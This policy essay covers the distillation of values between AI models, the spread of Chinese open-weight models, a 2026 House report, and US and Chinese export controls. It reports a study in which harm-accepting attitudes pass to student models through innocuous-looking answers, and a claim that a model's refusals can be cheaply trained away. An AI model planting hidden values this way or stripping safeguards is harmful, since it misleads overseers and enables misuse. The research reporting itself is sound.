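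A model's ordinary answers seem to pass on more of its values than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to avoid harming people and another to accept harm when it served a goal. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both answered correctly, trained student models on those answers, and tested the students on workplace scenarios in which meeting a target put people at risk. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

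| Student | Text used in training | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | All | 59 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | Without telltale words | 51 | 32 |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | All | 52 | 28 |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | Without telltale words | 46 | 37 |

The telltale words appeared in the roughly 2 percent of places where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many were words like "how" and "rather", which a person checking the data wouldn't suspect. Leaving them out reduced the difference between the students but didn't remove it. Later training in safer behaviour didn't remove it either.

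IBM's model had a different starting point from Alibaba's, so an attitude can pass from a Chinese model to an American one through correct answers to science questions. But when the teacher was a French model from Mistral, the effect was weaker, and IBM's model barely changed. The teachers also had no consistent effect on whether students refused openly harmful requests, which may partly explain why DeepSeek's distilled models inherited so few of R1's refusals.

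### Could Chinese models have taken on American attitudes?

Haslett and colleagues suggested distillation as one reason Chinese models answer moral surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Chinese developers mostly sought coding and reasoning skills from American models, so their models would have had to pick up any attitudes from answers about other subjects.

Liu and colleagues came fairly close to testing this. They gave Llama models opposing opinions on survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. Those models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. Every smaller model moved towards the opinions of the model whose answers it was trained on, although Qwen, a Chinese model, moved least. American opinions can therefore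 reach a Chinese model through answers to ordinary test questions.

But the researchers had deliberately trained those opinions into the teachers, and the Qwen student was tiny, with 1.7 billion weights, so their experiment doesn't show that Claude or GPT passed its everyday attitudes to Kimi or DeepSeek. Surveys of finished models can't show this either, because they can't separate distillation from other influences. To test it, someone could train two copies of one Chinese model on the same coding problems, one with Claude's solutions and the other with solutions by Chinese programmers, and then give both the World Values Survey.

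Even if distillation gave a Chinese model American attitudes, its developer could still train it afterwards to follow Beijing's line on Taiwan. The model would then give American-sounding answers about divorce and official Chinese ones about sovereignty, which is the pattern in the surveys and political tests.

### States and ordinary users

American values trained into a model with published weights are little protection against a rival state, which can pay to retrain it. Chinese law would require much of that retraining anyway, because a company that built a public chatbot in China on an American open model would have to make it meet the country's content rules. A military would mainly want to remove the model's refusals, which are among the easier behaviors to change.

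Most people use a model as an app provides it and never see its weights, so the model's original values matter much more for them than for people who work with the weights. This is why Ko used default settings for the Taiwan test.

It is hard to say how many users keep those defaults. R1 1776 had about 57,000 downloads in one month of 2025, which shows some demand for an altered model, but a single download can serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Not everyone can afford retraining on that scale, which Naseh and colleagues considered beyond an academic budget for a model of R1's size.

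Businesses often fine-tune a model to do a particular job and have no reason to think about its politics. The model's opinions may stay the same or change by accident, and the business will probably not check.

Ordinary users also depend on whoever runs the service. Perplexity retrained R1 once, and every customer who chose that model got the altered version. A government could order local companies to do the same with an American model, and users might never know that its answers had changed.

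## Would restricting American models lead other countries to use Chinese ones?

Some users would probably switch, but there seem to be no public figures on how many did after the United States cut off access to two American models in June 2026. Chinese open-weight models were already spreading quickly, even among American companies with full access to American models. Price and the freedom to customise a model explain much of that growth. Beijing has also drafted export controls on its own largest models, so other countries can't count on steady access to those either.

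### From a restriction to a Chinese model

Critics of controls on American models often argue that they lead other countries to use Chinese ones. That requires four things to be true: most countries can't train leading models themselves; they choose models that are open, cheap and dependable; they look for another supplier if American models stop being dependable; and the supplier they pick is Chinese.

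There is good evidence that most countries can't train leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski, who study what small and middle powers can realistically build, cite an index estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for advanced AI. In the same index, all fifty top-ranked models came from those two countries. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

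The evidence on price is also fairly good. Much less is known about whether users leave after a restriction and where they go, and the argument depends on both. Suppose a restriction leads 30 percent of an American developer's foreign customers to leave, and 40 percent of those choose a Chinese model. Then 12 percent of the developer's foreign customers have switched to Chinese models. The others who left might use a different American company's model, a French one, or an American open-weight model on their own servers.

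### How widely people use Chinese models

Most adoption figures count downloads from Hugging Face. In The Decoder, *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford researchers' figures for all downloads, and *China wins the open model race* reports a separate analysis of popular new models. The most recent figure comes from a House investigation, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

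| What the figure counts | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Downloads, as the House committees report them | Year before November 2026 | 41% | Not given |

The rise from 17 to 41 percent may partly reflect a change in what the researchers counted. Downloads are also only a rough measure of how much a model is used, since an automated testing system may download the same model every night.

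The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that Chinese models also lead usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, and attributes this mainly to their lower cost. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so they probably care more about price than a typical business does.

According to the article, a commission that advises Congress on China sees a further advantage in this use, because Chinese factories and logistics companies generate data as they adopt AI, and developers can use that data to improve their models. The commission's paper, *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), argues that China's open models and its industrial strength reinforce each other.

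American companies' use of Chinese models is documented in more detail than foreign companies' use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out.

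Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, since anyone can download the weights, and they pay only for the computers that run the models. Slashdot notes that some executives, including Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, openly recommend Chinese models as a way to cut costs.

Hosted Chinese models were often cheap too, but by December they had lost most of that price advantage, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. If customers choose Chinese models for their price, some should now be moving back to American ones.

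### The House report of November 2026

These company details come from a joint investigation by the House's China and Homeland Security committees, whose chairmen published their report on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

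The committees concluded that they often do. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they looked at, behind six Chinese models. The committees also found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, though this use is hard to track because downloading a model involves no contract or payment.

The chairmen also see the low prices of Chinese models as part of a deliberate strategy. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairmen expect dependence on Chinese models to become costly for customers who adopted them for their low prices.

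The report argues that the risks are growing as well. Its most specific example is a Z.AI model that initially refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. Bot Mutiny reports that someone could reduce the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious danger, but barring American companies from using the model would do little about it, because a criminal could still download it.

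The chairmen compare Chinese AI to equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The comparison is partly right. A company can build a Chinese model into its own product under a new name, as Anysphere did, and its customers may never find out. But DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately. The one exception it described was a model built into a larger system, which could take up to six months to replace. That is inconvenient, but far easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio towers. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

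Their 12 recommendations include:

- a national effort to build competitive American open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic government testing of Chinese models

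The bans would need clear rules about models built on other models, since a contractor could otherwise be using Kimi without knowing it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thinks companies left to themselves will always put a lower initial cost ahead of security.

The Washington research institute CSIS had raised a similar concern two months earlier. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argues that the United States bet on leading with the most advanced models, and that this strategy may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. American developers could keep the best models even while most of the world's businesses used others.

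### What allies did after June 2026

When the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers in allied countries lost access as suddenly as everyone else. Businesses using the models through large cloud companies were cut off at the same moment, and some had to stop partway through a task. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

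Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scramble for alternative suppliers, but give no figures for how many customers left or which models they chose. Much of the national AI spending they list began before June. Britain launched a £500 million phase of investment in domestic AI companies in April, for example, and a British consortium was already building an open-weight national model.

Part of the argument that it would rests on a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also built or revived their own. This is good evidence that the possibility of losing a service can push even friendly countries to spend billions on an alternative. But European governments were able to build Galileo themselves, whereas most can't build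 a leading AI model and would have to depend on someone else or accept a weaker one.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. A government should store the model's weights itself, regularly practise switching to it, and have somewhere to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that suitable national facilities would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

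A country that follows this advice would add Chinese models without giving up American ones. Its ministries might work with Claude every day and keep Kimi K3 on a server in case Claude became unavailable. The backup would count as Chinese adoption in download figures, but China would gain little influence from a model that nobody was using.

Some countries also have reason not to turn to China, because they rely on American chips and risk losing them if they move too close to Beijing. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China in return for American chips and a huge data centre project. In an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

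### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month after the American models went offline (AsiaOne, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). Washington soon began debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, links concern about these models to their growing use abroad.

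Restricting access to Chinese models and adding their developers to the Entity List were among the options under discussion, partly in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models.

The Entity List would have been a poor way to stop Americans from using the models, because it controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. For example, Z.AI was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2.

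Two groups of companies wrote in defence of open models. One of them, the Little Tech Association, represents 179 founders and member companies. On 22 July it asked White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary to preserve American companies' access to open models from any country. It wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how. It accepted stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in a rival country controls or operates remotely. But it saw no reason to apply those rules to an American company that runs published weights on its own servers and sends nothing abroad.

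Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and others published a joint statement about security. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not initially sign that statement. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Axios, say they were arguing the opposite to policymakers that same week. Both companies would gain if their customers could not use free Chinese models, just as Nvidia gains when companies buy chips to run those models. OpenAI later signed what was apparently an expanded version of the statement.

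*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that an American ban on Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage, because developers everywhere else would continue to use the models, and that it could upset talks with Beijing on AI safety. The first objection is hard to answer if the aim is to limit China's influence abroad. A ban would reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States but would have almost no effect on their use in a country such as Indonesia, unless companies there ran them on an American cloud.

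Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had imposed neither a general ban nor new Entity List restrictions over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines limits on government purchasing, support for American open models, and developers' own defences against copying. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because such edits could help them extract Claude's reasoning. The House chairmen's nonbinding recommendations in November followed the same approach.

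### China's own export controls

Beijing was considering restrictions too. In July, Trivium China described both governments as constraining Chinese open models, with Beijing limiting their spread abroad and Washington limiting their entry into the United States.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry published a proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that China bans or restricts from export (MOFCOM, Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies and could not export banned ones.

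A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The first test uses the same threshold as the American Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The ranking test would also cover an efficient model that needed far fewer operations, which the American rule would have missed. But a developer can't know in advance where its model will rank, and different evaluations can rank the same model differently.

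Under the draft, Chinese companies could let foreigners use even their largest models through an API, a website or an app. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though the rules would be looser if the company installed it on its own cloud. This is almost the reverse of the American directive of June 2026, which restricted the use of models whose weights never left the developer.

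The draft also does not cover technology that is already public. A new open-source release would still count as an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says in its answers to reporters on iFeng that approval would come almost as soon as the developer applied.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and Token Runner had found no final version as of 28 October. But one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and tell the ministry who will receive it and why. Because companies register rather than apply for a licence, the ministry gets information but does not yet have a formal power to refuse. A week after the announcement, MiniMax said it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

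### Kimi K3 under the draft

The ministry has not said which models the draft would cover, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would be restricted on size alone, regardless of its ranking or how many operations Moonshot used to train it. Under the ranking test alone, Kimi K3 could have needed a licence in July, when it came third on the Artificial Analysis index, but not in early December, when American models held all ten top places.

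If the draft became law unchanged, the treatment of Kimi K3 and a successor of the same size would depend on how foreigners got them.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API or app | No control |
| Uses Kimi K3 weights that are already public | No control |
| Downloads the successor after Moonshot publishes its weights | Moonshot needs a licence to publish, which it gets automatically |
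| Has Moonshot install the unpublished successor on the user's own servers | Moonshot needs a licence |

Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's full weights by 27 July, nearly three months before the announcement.

The draft would probably change little at first, since new open releases would get automatic approval. But officials would have a list of each developer's releases and a licensing system already in place, so they could stop a particular release by ending its automatic approval. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

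Access to future Chinese models isn't assured either, which weakens the claim that unreliable American supply will drive countries to China. A country that switches from Claude to Kimi K3 gets a model that nobody can take away, but it has no assurance of getting the next one. If Beijing closed its best models and offered only hosted access, foreign customers would depend on a Chinese company's servers, and China could cut them off as quickly as the United States cut off users of Fable 5. They would also have to send their data to that company, which they don't have to do when they run a downloaded model.

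American restrictions could still help China in the meantime, because a business choosing a model for the next two years may care more about what it can download today than about what Beijing might do in 2028.

### Would lifting American controls win users back?

Lifting the controls probably wouldn't win back many users by itself, because most people chose Chinese models for other reasons. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, for example, are American companies that could buy any American model. Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models by September 2025, and the committees began their investigation in April 2026, two months before the directive.

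The companies also wanted models they could download and run themselves. Airbnb could train Qwen on its own support cases and run the result on servers it chose. It could not have downloaded Claude even without American export controls, because Claude is a closed model. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues find in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers design their open models for efficiency and flexible use.

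A good American open-weight model at a similar cost would probably do more to win such companies back, and both the House chairmen and the Little Tech Association want one. If DoorDash is right that it can replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, American developers could regain customers quickly once they offered a competitive model.

This argument is weaker for foreign governments, hospitals and power companies. They may pay more for a model they know they can keep using, and the events of June gave them a reason to doubt American supply. There are fewer of them than ordinary businesses, but their choices matter more to a country's security. A published promise from the US government to consult allies and give notice before cutting off a model might reassure them, though given the experience with GPS, some would still want their own fallback.

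American developers and cloud companies probably already have the records needed to measure the effect. The June shutdown cut off both American and foreign customers, but mainly the foreign ones had reason to fear another. If foreign customers were much slower than American ones to return to Fable 5 after 1 July, the restriction probably made them lose trust in Anthropic. The companies could then check how many of the customers who had not returned had switched to a Chinese model and how many to OpenAI or Google.
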